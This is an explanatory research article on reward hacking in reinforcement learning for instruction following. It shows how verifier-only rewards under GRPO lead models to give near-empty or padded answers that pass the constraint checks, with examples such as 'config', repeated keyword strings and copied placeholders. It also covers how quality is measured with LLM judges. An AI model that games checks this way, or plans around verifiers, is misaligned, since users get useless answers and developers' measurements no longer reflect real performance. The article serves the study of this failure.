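# Reward hacking in instruction-following reinforcement learning: answers that meet the constraints but do not help, and what happens when a quality term is added

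## Background: training models to follow instructions with automatic checks

In research on large language models, instruction following means carrying out a user's task in the way the user specified. A short program can check some specifications, such as a word count or a required keyword, but judging whether the answer is good takes a person or another model. By 2023 researchers were using such programs to test models, and since 2024 they have also used them to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the programs score them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models trained this way meet more of the user's specifications, but in some documented cases they also write answers that meet every specification and are of little use.

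### Requests, constraints and verifiers

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into a request x, which is the task, and constraints c, which are the conditions that the answer y has to meet. In an example from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the request is a recipe for tiramisu and the constraint is that no word may occur more than once. Constraint satisfaction is the share of constraints (or of whole prompts) that a model's answers meet, and response quality is how well the answers serve the request. Meeting the tiramisu constraint lowers response quality, since a readable recipe repeats "the" and probably "mascarpone".

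A verifier is a program that returns 1 (pass) or 0 (fail) for one constraint. For the rule against repeated words, four steps are enough:

1. Put the answer in lower case and delete the punctuation.
2. Split the text into words at the spaces.
3. Count all the words, then count the different words.
4. Return 1 if the two counts are equal, and 0 if they are not.

The request appears nowhere in these steps. An ingenious recipe without a single repetition returns 1, and so does the one-word answer "tiramisu".

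### IFEval and IFBench

The first widely used benchmark of this kind was Google's IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). To avoid both the cost of human raters and the possible bias of model raters, it uses only instructions that can be checked objectively, such as "write 450 to 500 words" but not "write with a funny tone". Its 25 constraint templates cover features such as length, keywords, letter case, punctuation and output format. The researchers built its 541 prompts by appending one to three constraints to a base request, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then checking and editing every prompt by hand.

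Even simple checks can give the wrong result. If an email has to end with a given phrase and the model puts the phrase in bold, the formatting marks break an exact text match, although any reader would accept the email. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. For the strict score, they run the verifier on the answer as it stands. For the loose score, they run it on eight versions of the answer, which are the original and every combination of removing the bold and italic marks, removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line. The answer passes if any of the eight versions passes. The loose score reduces false failures, but it also lets some bad answers through, such as one that meets its word limit only after a line is removed.

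Scores can also count either individual constraints or prompts whose constraints are all satisfied. Under strict scoring in November 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of IFEval's individual constraints, but it satisfied every constraint in only 76.9% of prompts. Yoon and colleagues measure constraint satisfaction on IFBench with the prompt-level loose score.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to succeed IFEval, which had become too easy. By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, and Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had fitted their models to its 25 templates. IFBench has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Most of the prompts add one or two constraints to a real user's request, taken from unreleased data in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The constraints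 are harder than IFEval's and often stranger, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, words whose lengths are all prime numbers, or an emoji after every sentence. When IFBench was released, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Like IFEval, it has strict and loose scores.

Some IFBench items do not fit the split into request and constraint. In the "custom" group, the constraint comes with its own task, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order. Under two of the copying constraints, the model must ignore the request, so the correct answer does not address it. These are only two of the 58 constraints, but because of them a model cannot, and should not, get a perfect response-quality score on every prompt.

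### From test to training signal

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used verifiers as a source of reward and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their report, *Tülu 3*, describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. RLVR was the last of several training stages. Supervised fine-tuning first taught a pretrained model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In the RLVR stage, the model wrote its own answers, and a program gave each one a reward of 10 if it passed and 0 if it failed.

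The training set held 29,946 prompts, exactly half mathematics problems and half requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A program checks the answers to both kinds of prompt. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer with the known solution, so a pass means that the model has done the task, whereas a pass on a constraint prompt means only that the answer has the right form.

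Pyatkin and colleagues developed the constraint half into a separate recipe, IF-RLVR. They draw a request at random from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data and append between one and n constraints, with n as high as six, using a table of conflicts to avoid combining constraints that contradict each other. The constraints are IFEval's 25 plus 29 new ones, a set they call IFTrain. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and the released version that Yoon and colleagues trained on has 95,373, with one to five constraints each. Models trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt did better on both IFEval and IFBench than models trained with fewer, although IFEval never combines more than three constraints and IFBench never more than two.

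Since IFEval's templates are in the training data, a high IFEval score after IF-RLVR shows mainly that the training worked. IFBench tests whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar constraints. Its constraints are mostly separate from those in IFTrain, but the two published lists share one almost word for word (a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence), and a few others are closely related.

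With several constraints in a prompt, the pass and fail results have to become one number. Yoon and colleagues take the mean. If the prompt has n constraints and vᵢ is the result of the i-th verifier, the verifier reward is

r(c, y) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

so an answer that passes three checks out of four earns 0.75. The request x is absent from the formula, as it was from the four steps above.

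### How GRPO uses the reward

Tülu 3 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward. Most later work on constraints, including both IF-RLVR studies above, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. GRPO has no second network and instead compares the model's answers with one another. One round of GRPO works as follows.

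1. The current model writes a group of G answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt. Yoon and colleagues use 8, Pyatkin and colleagues usually 16.
2. The verifiers score each answer, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far the answer stands above or below its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

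4. An update raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the objective also includes clipping, which limits how much one update can gain by shifting the probability of a token.

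Suppose a prompt has one constraint and 2 of 8 answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 passes, its advantage rises to about 2.65. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, regardless of why it passed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the verifiers contribute nothing to the update.

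The two IF-RLVR papers define the reward slightly differently. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum of the verifier results, while Yoon and colleagues use the mean. With equal weights, this makes no difference to GRPO, because all the answers in a group face the same n constraints and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant factor between the two rewards. The difference matters once the reward includes a fixed-size bonus for quality. On a prompt with five constraints, a bonus of 0.1 is worth half a constraint under the mean and a tenth of one under the sum.

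### The KL penalty

Training of this kind usually includes a brake. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes the standard form: the developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the trained model a cost for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For answers y that the trained model π writes to a prompt, it is the average of

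log π(y | x, c) − log π_ref(y | x, c)

where π_ref is the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the old one would have found unlikely. A coefficient β sets the price. Tülu 3 subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO normally puts it directly into the training objective. Yoon and colleagues set β to 0.001 and the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model used 0.05, though the two numbers do not compare directly, because the algorithms and the reward scales differ.

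### Other ways to score an answer

A verifier does not measure quality, so developers who want to protect quality need a score from another source. Three sources are common. An auxiliary term is any bonus, penalty or condition that a developer builds from these sources and attaches to the verifier reward.

A reward model is a network that scores an answer with a single number. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with which answer a person or a model preferred. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the probability that answer a is preferred to answer b is the logistic function of a's score minus b's score. Training fits the scores to the recorded preferences.

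An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate, compare or check answers. Both Pyatkin and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues measure response quality with a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 against the request.

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not. Like a set of verifiers, a rubric splits the evaluation into separate checks, but these checks can cover the answer's substance, and their results depend on the judge's interpretation.

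### Reward hacking and its first appearance

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward without serving the reward's purpose. Over-optimisation is the same problem seen over the course of training, where past some point the measured reward keeps rising while what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Authors often use the terms interchangeably, and Pyatkin and colleagues apply both to their own models. The idea is older than RLVR. *RLHF Deciphered* describes models that exploit errors in a learned reward model until they produce nonsense. A word-count verifier has few errors of that sort, but a reward made only of such checks does not measure whether the answer fulfils the request.

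The first report of RLVR was also an early report of its over-optimisation. Under the heading "Overoptimization Happens", Lambert and colleagues write that a lower β let the model move further from its starting point, which typically lowered its average score across their evaluations. The supporting curves come from training runs on grade-school mathematics. In one of the two comparisons they cite, however, the run that moved furthest from its starting point had the highest average score.

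For constraint prompts, the paper's evidence is a few sample answers in an appendix, with no count of how often good or bad answers occurred. The bad samples, which the paper describes as having no meaningful content, come from a run with the penalty coefficient β at 0.01. For contrast, the paper presents five samples from a run with β at 0.1 as healthy. All five answer the same odd request, to measure the length of a pen that the model cannot see, and one consists only of the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". The appendix shows that the failure happens when the penalty is weak, but the label-only answer is a reason to doubt that a penalty ten times stronger had removed the problem.

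## How a verifier reward leads to compliant but empty answers

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to state what a reward built only from verifiers leaves out. Let p(y | x, c) be the probability that an ideal model, one that does justice to both the request x and the constraints c, would give the answer y. Then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The constraint term, log p(c | y, x), measures how likely it is that the answer meets the constraints. The request term, log p(y | x), measures how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. The remaining term, log p(c | x), is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which answer is best.

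If the verifier makes no errors, p(c | y, x) is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. The formula then takes the answers the ideal model might give to the bare request, removes those that fail the check, and scales up the probabilities of the others until they sum to one. An answer that makes little sense as a reply to the request was improbable before this filtering, and it remains improbable compared with the sensible answers that also pass.

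IF-RLVR uses the verifier reward in place of the constraint term but has no substitute for the request term. Yoon and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, by calculating how probable its answers to IFBench prompts were under the reference policy, given the request alone. The average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 before training to −5.91 after it, which is equivalent to a drop in probability from about 22% per token to about 0.3%. The trained model was therefore writing text that the model before training would hardly ever have produced in reply to the request.

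The KL penalty restores some of what the verifier reward leaves out, but its effect is small at the β of 0.001 that Yoon and colleagues used. If the penalty were subtracted directly from the reward, a change of 100 in an answer's log-probability would change the reward by 0.1, while passing a single-constraint prompt adds 1. The decomposition also does not show that likelihood is the right thing to add, because the request term is a probability, not a measure of quality. A phrase repeated many times is highly predictable but uninformative, and Yoon and colleagues had to guard against such repetition when they built a remedy from the term.

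Answers become less helpful because, for many constraints, an answer with less content is more likely to pass. Otherwise, a reward that doesn't depend on the request could in principle leave answers as helpful as they were.

### Limits favour short answers

Many constraints in IFTrain and IFBench are rules that each additional word or sentence can break, such as using no word more than five times, never starting two neighbouring words with the same letter, using no full stops, or putting square brackets around every word. Suppose each sentence breaks such a rule with probability 0.05, independently of the others. An answer of n sentences then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, so a model that cuts its answers from twenty sentences to one raises its pass rate from 0.36 to 0.95 without getting any better at following the rule.

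Real constraints deviate from this formula in both directions. Under the limit on repeated words, the risk grows as the answer goes on, because common words like "the" and "of" get closer to the limit. An answer of five words or fewer cannot break the rule, so brevity helps more than the formula predicts. Brevity probably helps less than predicted under the square-bracket constraint, since a model that has bracketed its first thirty words is likely to continue.

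One word can also satisfy several constraints at once. A reply that consists only of a required keyword meets six separate constraints on the IFTrain list, as they are worded: it contains the keyword, begins with it, ends with it, repeats no word, has no full stop, and has no exclamation mark.

Such answers do appear in training. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain prompts. The median length of its answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, by which time the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 after 390 steps. Some of the high-scoring rollouts at step 180 contained little except the tokens needed to meet the constraints. In Yoon and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B run, the average answer to an IFBench prompt shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

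GRPO does not shorten answers under every reward. Goldstein and colleagues also trained the same model on their own prompts, where most of the reward depends on content the answer must include, and saw no such collapse. The result was the same when they gave these prompts IFTrain's flat format and style of constraint. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that the reward, rather than the algorithm, causes the collapse.

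### From a lucky pass to a habit

A single group is the simplest illustration of how the algorithm turns a difference in pass rates into a change of behaviour. Suppose a prompt has one limit and a group of eight rollouts, in which two short answers pass and six full ones fail. By the arithmetic of the previous section, each short answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each full answer has an advantage of −0.58.

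Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update also makes the token that ends a short answer early more likely and accurate explanations in the full answers less likely. If an answer failed because "the" occurred a sixth time, the explanation around that word becomes less likely too.

Training can favour short answers even when some full answers pass. Suppose that two of the six full answers also meet the limit. Four of the eight answers now pass, each with an advantage of +1, and four fail, each with −1. The short answers average +1 and the full ones average −0.33. These averages would be equal only if full answers passed as often as short ones.

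In the next round the model samples more short answers, and the cycle repeats until nearly every rollout passes. When all eight rollouts in a group pass, the verifiers produce no update, so nothing in training restores the lost content.

Length can keep falling even then, as it did for Goldstein and colleagues between steps 180 and 390. Dividing by the standard deviation would explain this, although they did not test that explanation. When seven of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure has −2.65. If the failures are mostly the longer answers, training on these groups continues to favor shorter ones.

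The habit then spreads to prompts where it brings no benefit. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the user asks for an explanation of a Python function that builds a configuration class, with no word used more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and was rated 7 out of 10 for quality. After IF-RLVR, the model's whole answer was the word "config", which also passed but was rated 1.

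Pyatkin and colleagues say that models trained with a verifier reward over-prioritise the constraint relative to the full instruction. They discuss prompts where the two conflict, such as a request for a one-sentence summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, but the Python prompt had none. The three-sentence explanation already met the limit, so a model that put constraints first could have kept it. Yoon and colleagues found that quality also fell, on average, across the prompts that their models passed both before and after training. These losses are better explained by a reward that omits the request than by a model that gives constraints too much priority.

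### Minimum requirements favour filler

When a constraint sets a minimum, a short answer fails, and the easiest way to pass is to add text that takes no effort to write. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from an over-optimised model. The user poses a word problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price, and asks which reduction gives the highest profit. The answer must also contain at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections.

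With a reduction of d yuan, the daily profit is (40 − d)(20 + 25d), which is highest at d = 19.6, where it is 10,404 yuan. This solution takes only a few lines, so even an honest answer would need several hundred words of padding to reach the minimum. The model did not give the solution. It wrote the four keywords in bold, followed by "interview" twice, and kept repeating this six-word sequence. Exactly 162 copies reach the 972-word minimum, and the first three meet all the other requirements.

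A long and relevant answer would have earned the same reward, but it is harder to produce reliably. The model has to fill 972 words with relevant content, work "shoulder" into a calculation about flowers, and keep writing after the solution is finished. Repeating a string of keywords avoids these difficulties, and the loop is easy to sustain because each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. For the same reason, the request term may not penalize such an answer very heavily if the term is averaged over the tokens.

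Upper limits on length favour short answers and minimums favour long ones, so length alone is an unreliable sign of this failure. Goldstein and colleagues found both short and long failures in the same run. By step 390, when the median answer had fallen to 18 words, the rollouts included empty section headers and long repetitions of a single phrase.

### Four exploit patterns

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, sorted the shortcuts that they observed into four patterns:

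- **Copied format markers:** the answer reproduces a placeholder such as `<<title>>` or `[name]` where the content should be.
- **Dummy lists:** the answer has the right number of items, but the items are empty of meaning.
- **Repetition:** the answer reaches a required count with repeated characters or words, such as "p p p".
- **Copied section delimiters:** the answer reproduces the section labels without writing the sections.

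They also collected outputs from a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without a separate check on whether the answer served the user's intent. The four outputs below are examples of these patterns.

| Pattern | Request and constraint | Part of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copied format marker | Say which basketball team is based in Plymouth, using at least two placeholders such as `[author]` | `[author] is very proud to have [team] play at [place]` |
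| Dummy list | Write a dialogue about technology in exactly three bullet points | `bullet 2 - a concise question` |
| Repetition | Give a title for a passage on the government of Washington, D.C., in capitals and with at least three highlighted sections | `IT IS A CHALLENGE TO *SECTION* OF THE TEXT` |
| Copied section delimiter | Write a question about the launch of a video game, in four sections that each start with "Section X" | `Section 2 starts with "Section 2"` |

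The prompts help explain why copying is so common. Constraints usually include a sample to make the required format clear. A typical one requires a title in double angular brackets and gives `<<title>>` as the form. The verifier checks the answer for an opening pair of brackets, some text and a closing pair, so a model that copies the sample will always pass, whatever the request was. An original title would also pass, but writing one takes an extra step and earns no more reward.

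To measure how often models did this, Guo and colleagues wrote a set of trap prompts, each with a list of telltale strings, and counted the share of prompts on which the answer contained at least one of the strings. They kept this count out of the reward so that training could not teach the model to avoid detection. With script checks as the only reward, the share peaked at 66%. The prompts are meant to provoke the behaviour, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The count can also miss cases, because it covers only the strings that the researchers thought of in advance.

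In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the items in a dummy list come from the request instead of the constraint. The user wants definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model defined all four in ordinary prose and failed the check. After IF-RLVR, the model wrote only the four names, each preceded by "!?!?". This answer passed but was rated 1 out of 10 for quality, while the starting model's answer was rated 5. The format left room for the definitions, and the same starting model included them when Yoon and colleagues trained it with a modified reward.

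The answer "config" does not fit any of the four patterns. In those patterns, the answer includes something the program searches for, but "config" passes because it contains almost nothing that the program could mark as wrong. Guo and colleagues took their program-checked constraints from IFEval, where many items require the answer to contain something, such as a title, a placeholder or a number of highlighted sections. IFTrain and IFBench add more rules that apply to every word or sentence, and near-empty answers are the natural shortcut for satisfying those. A list of patterns from one set of constraints may therefore miss the main failure on another.

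### Why harder constraints make the shortcut more attractive

The benefit of a short answer depends on how often full answers fail. The next table extends the earlier illustration to an easy, a moderate and a hard limit. In the illustration, 5% of the model's answers have one sentence before training and the other 95% have twenty.

| Chance that a sentence breaks the rule | One-sentence answers that pass | Twenty-sentence answers that pass | One-sentence answers as a share of all passes |
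|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 82% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 1% | 79% |

The verifier works correctly in all three cases. Under the easy limit, the answers that pass are much like those the model already writes, so reinforcing them changes little. Under the hard limit, nearly 80% of the answers that pass are of a kind the model gives only 5% of the time.

GRPO then gives these rare passes a large weight. Before IF-RLVR, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues started from met only 7.0% of IFBench's word-level constraints, such as using only words of prime length. If every rollout had a 7% chance of passing, 56% of groups of eight would contain no pass, and the model would learn nothing from them. Another 34% would contain exactly one pass, with an advantage of +2.65. The model would learn about such a constraint mostly from single lucky answers,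 and if those were mostly short, it would learn to write short answers. These shares are only a rough guide, because the chance of passing varies from prompt to prompt and the training constraints differ from the test ones.

Putting several constraints in one prompt has a similar effect, and its size depends on how the developers combine the results. Suppose a prompt has four constraints, and a ten-sentence answer meets each one with probability 0.60, while a one-sentence answer meets each with probability 0.95. Yoon and colleagues average the results, so the expected rewards are 0.60 and 0.95, and the short answer earns about one and a half times as much as the long one. Guo and colleagues give a reward only if the answer meets every constraint. If the four results are independent, the expected rewards are then 0.13 and 0.81, and the short answer earns about six times as much.

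Across the five model settings that Yoon and colleagues trained, the starting models did worst on word-level constraints. IF-RLVR improved constraint satisfaction most on these constraints, but it also reduced response quality most and made responses markedly shorter. For the Tülu 3 model of Pyatkin and colleagues, the pass rate on these constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Some quality would be lost under any kind of training, because a paragraph made only of words with prime lengths is bound to read badly. The shorter responses are harder to attribute to the constraints themselves, since most of them do not ask for a short answer. This suggests that some of the gain in the pass rate came from writing less rather than from greater skill with words.

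### Selection without intent

Guo and colleagues say their examples show "how models game rewards while avoiding actual task completion", but training can produce this behavior without the model intending it. Sampled answers vary by chance, the verifiers pass some of them, and the update makes those more probable. The same change would occur in a model with no representation of the verifier, the user or its own training, as long as a few of its early answers were short or formulaic enough to pass.

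The shortcuts build partly on what the model already writes before training. Yoon and colleagues show two answers to a request to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The starting model wrote eleven sentences. Ten were about physics, some of them repetitive, and the last was "Every sentence ends with an emoji." After IF-RLVR, the answer had two sentences, a short definition and the same remark about emojis. The model had kept a sentence it already tended to write and dropped most of the explanation.

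The outputs also hardly count as deception in the usual sense of giving someone a false belief. A customer who asks about flower prices and receives "shoulder" 162 times knows at once that something has gone wrong. Only the program accepts the answer, and its result is correct for the one thing it tests.

A model could still represent the checks and plan around them. This is more plausible for a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its final answers might look the same as those of a model that doesn't plan this way, so researchers would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as reasoning in which the model describes the verifier and works out how little it can write and still pass.

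## Measuring the quality of an answer apart from its constraints

The one-word answer "config" and a three-sentence explanation of the same function both pass a limit on repeated words, so verifier results can't show how much quality a model has lost. Researchers need a second measurement, most often a rating from a language model. They also compare answers in pairs, calculate how predictable the text is, or search for known shortcuts. Some of these methods count obeying a constraint as a loss of quality.

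### Rating the answer against the request alone

Pyatkin and colleagues set up the rating procedure that Yoon and colleagues later adopted:

1. The model receives the full prompt, with the request x and the constraints c, and writes an answer y.
2. The researchers remove the constraints from the prompt.
3. An LLM judge receives the bare request and the answer, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10.
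4. The researchers average the ratings over all prompts.

Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the models they trained. For released frontier models, they averaged the ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The judge prompt defines five criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. It also tells the judge to consider "how well it conforms to the constraints", even though step 2 has removed them. A judge might apply this phrase to conditions in the request itself, such as the length in a request for a one-sentence summary, or it might infer the missing constraints from the form of the answer. Neither paper tests the prompt without the phrase, so its effect is unknown. It is also unclear whether the judge receives c when Yoon and colleagues use the rating as a reward. Their formula lists c among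 the judge's inputs, but their appendix says that the same prompt rates y as an answer to x.

An average rating also doesn't show how a drop in quality is spread across answers. A fall of 1.5 points could mean that every answer got slightly worse, or that a quarter of the answers fell from 7 to 1 and the rest stayed the same. The second case is much worse for the users who get the ruined answers, and only the full distribution of ratings would distinguish it from the first.

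### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

Some constraints, like the ban on repeated words in the tiramisu recipe or the alphabetical order in the one-sentence summary, lower the highest rating an answer can get. A judge that does not know about the ban will rate a recipe that follows it lower than a normal recipe that breaks it.

The total loss on a prompt therefore has two parts:

Q_free − Q_model = (Q_free − Q_best) + (Q_best − Q_model)

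Here Q_free is the rating of a good answer to the request alone, Q_best is the highest rating that an answer meeting the constraint can get, and Q_model is the rating of the model's actual answer. The first bracket is the unavoidable loss and the second is the avoidable one. If the three ratings for the tiramisu recipe were 8, 4 and 3, the total loss would be five points, of which four were unavoidable and one was avoidable.

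Q_best is hard to measure, and the usual comparisons leave it out. Yoon and colleagues compare each frontier model's answers with and without the added constraints. This shows that the models can handle the requests, but it gives only the total loss in quality. When ratings are compared before and after training, part of any fall may come from obeying the constraint, because a starting model that failed the check may have kept its high rating by ignoring the constraint.

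A more informative comparison uses only prompts where the model passed both before and after training. The earlier answer shows that it was possible to meet the constraint and still get that rating, so any fall below it was avoidable. For the Python function, the starting model's passing answer was rated 7 and "config" was rated 1, so at least six points of the loss were avoidable. Yoon and colleagues report this group of prompts separately. However, starting models mostly pass the easier constraints, so these prompts provide little evidence about the hard ones, where the unavoidable loss is probably largest.

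For the hard constraints, researchers could collect many answers to each prompt from strong models or human writers, discard those that fail the verifier, and rate the rest. The best rating would be a lower bound on Q_best. In Yoon and colleagues' example of the four musical forms, the starting model had no passing answer, but a model trained with a modified reward passed with full definitions. That answer was rated 6 and the bare list of names was rated 1, so at least five points of the loss were avoidable. Neither paper makes this comparison across a whole benchmark.

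Constraints and quality conflict most in the two IFBench constraints that tell the model not to answer the request. If the 58 constraints were spread evenly over the 300 prompts, about ten prompts would carry one of these two. A model that learned to obey them, and whose rating on those prompts fell from 7 to 1, would lose about 0.2 points on its overall average despite following the instructions correctly. This is much smaller than the average fall of about 1.5 points that Yoon and colleagues measured after verifier-only training, but it matters when two methods differ by only 0.1 points.

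Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts manually. This removes outright contradictions between task and constraint, but it can't remove constraints that merely make a good answer worse.

The same problem affects their analysis of released models. They correlated verifier results with judge ratings and found the most negative correlation for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they took as a sign that this model focuses on constraints at the expense of the request. But the correlation could be negative even if a model loses no more quality than the constraints require. Suppose a model gives the best answer a constraint allows whenever it obeys the constraint, and a normal answer whenever it fails. Its passing answers would still be rated lower than its failing ones.

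Another solution is to give the judge the constraints as well. Rubric-based benchmarks do something like this, because their criteria cover both content and constraints. Yoon and colleagues use three of them, including ComplexBench, which reports separate scores for format and "utility", which covers usefulness and factual accuracy. With such benchmarks, an answer doesn't lose points for following the constraints, but the judge also assesses compliance, so its mistakes can affect both scores.

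### Judge bias and the lack of human checks

LLM judges tend to score longer answers higher, and this judge prompt encourages that. Its depth criterion is whether the answer covers the topic "thoroughly, with sufficient detail". An answer can't meet this criterion if the constraint is to pick one of several options and give no explanation. Since verifier-only training often shortens answers, a bias toward length would make the loss in quality look larger than it is.

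But length alone does not explain the ratings. In one of Yoon and colleagues' runs with a different reward, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and the average rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The judge may still rate a detailed answer above a concise one that serves the user equally well.

Judges can also favour certain styles, or answers from their own model family. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses panels of three judges in some evaluations to reduce family bias, and adjusts some health-related scores for length. In a before-and-after comparison of one Qwen model rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, any family preference should mostly cancel out, because both sets of answers come from the same family. Style is more of a concern, because several constraints deliberately make an answer look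 strange, for instance by forbidding spaces, and a judge that has not received the constraint may rate the answer lower for it.

The two studies that rely most on these ratings, by Pyatkin and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues, report neither human ratings of the answers nor any measure of agreement between their judges and people. The human annotators of IFBench checked the prompts, not the answers. Yoon and colleagues repeat each evaluation three times and give the standard deviation, but this measures only random variation and would not reveal a consistent bias, such as undervaluing short answers.

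This matters more when the difference is small. Any reader can confirm that "config" is a worse explanation than three accurate sentences, but readers can't confirm a small difference between averages in the same way. A few dozen human ratings per model would provide a partial check.

### Comparing two answers directly

A judge can also choose between two answers to the same prompt. This avoids the question of what a 6 means, but it introduces position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. Yoon and colleagues control for it with a procedure from MT-Bench, an earlier chat benchmark. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A method wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and every other outcome without a consistent winner is a tie. With W wins, T ties and L losses, the adjusted win rate is

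(W + 0.5 × T) / (W + T + L)

For example, with 200 wins, 60 ties and 40 losses, the rate is 230/300, or about 77%. A judge that always picked the first answer would contradict itself on every pair, so the rate would be 50%. Swapping the order therefore prevents position bias from creating a false winner, though it can pull the rate towards 50% when there is a real difference.

Comparing each pair of answers in both orders does not correct for a preference for longer answers, because that preference is the same in either order. The win rate also does not measure how much better the winning answer is, so 77% could come from many slight improvements or from many bad answers that became good.

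Comparing two answers to the same prompt reduces the problem of unavoidable loss because both face the same constraint, but the problem returns when only one of them obeys it. Yoon and colleagues compare their method with verifier-only training, which satisfies more constraints. Some of their method's wins may therefore come from prompts where it broke the constraint and could write freely. The paper does not include the pairwise judge's prompt, so it is unclear whether the judge received the constraints. Whether or not it did, counting only the pairs in which both answers satisfy the constraints would exclude those wins.

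In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares the model's answers to general requests with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. Because judges favour long answers, the benchmark also has a length-controlled version, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Pyatkin and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores without saying which version they used.

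AlpacaEval's prompts have no added verifiable constraints, so a lower score after training can't result from obeying one and shows that the training has damaged ordinary answers. A score that holds steady doesn't show that constrained answers are good, because a model could answer plain requests well and still give empty answers whenever a constraint appears.

The score also has to be compared with the model's score before reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues' model trained from the Qwen2.5 base scored only 1.1, but they say its results outside instruction following were low because it had no earlier post-training. Without the earlier score, the 1.1 is not evidence of a decline.

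### Perplexity and the older form of the trade-off

Researchers faced a similar trade-off before chat models, in work on controlled text generation. This work aimed to make a model write with a chosen attribute, such as positive sentiment or a given topic. Stronger control often produced worse text, so researchers reported how reliably the text had the attribute separately from its fluency, which they usually measured by perplexity.

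To calculate it, a separate language model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th token. A perplexity of 5 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. By the same formula, the drop in log-probability that Yoon and colleagues measured after verifier-only training is a rise in perplexity from about 4.5 to about 370. Their scoring model also reads the request first, which the older measurements did not usually require.

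*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) is an early example. It describes a system that rewrites texts to change several attributes at once. The researchers checked the attributes with a classifier, measured fluency by perplexity under a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, and measured how much of the original content survived. They found that settings that changed the attributes more successfully preserved less of the content. Content preservation is the closest of the three measures to response quality, because a fluent rewrite can still lose what the original text was about.

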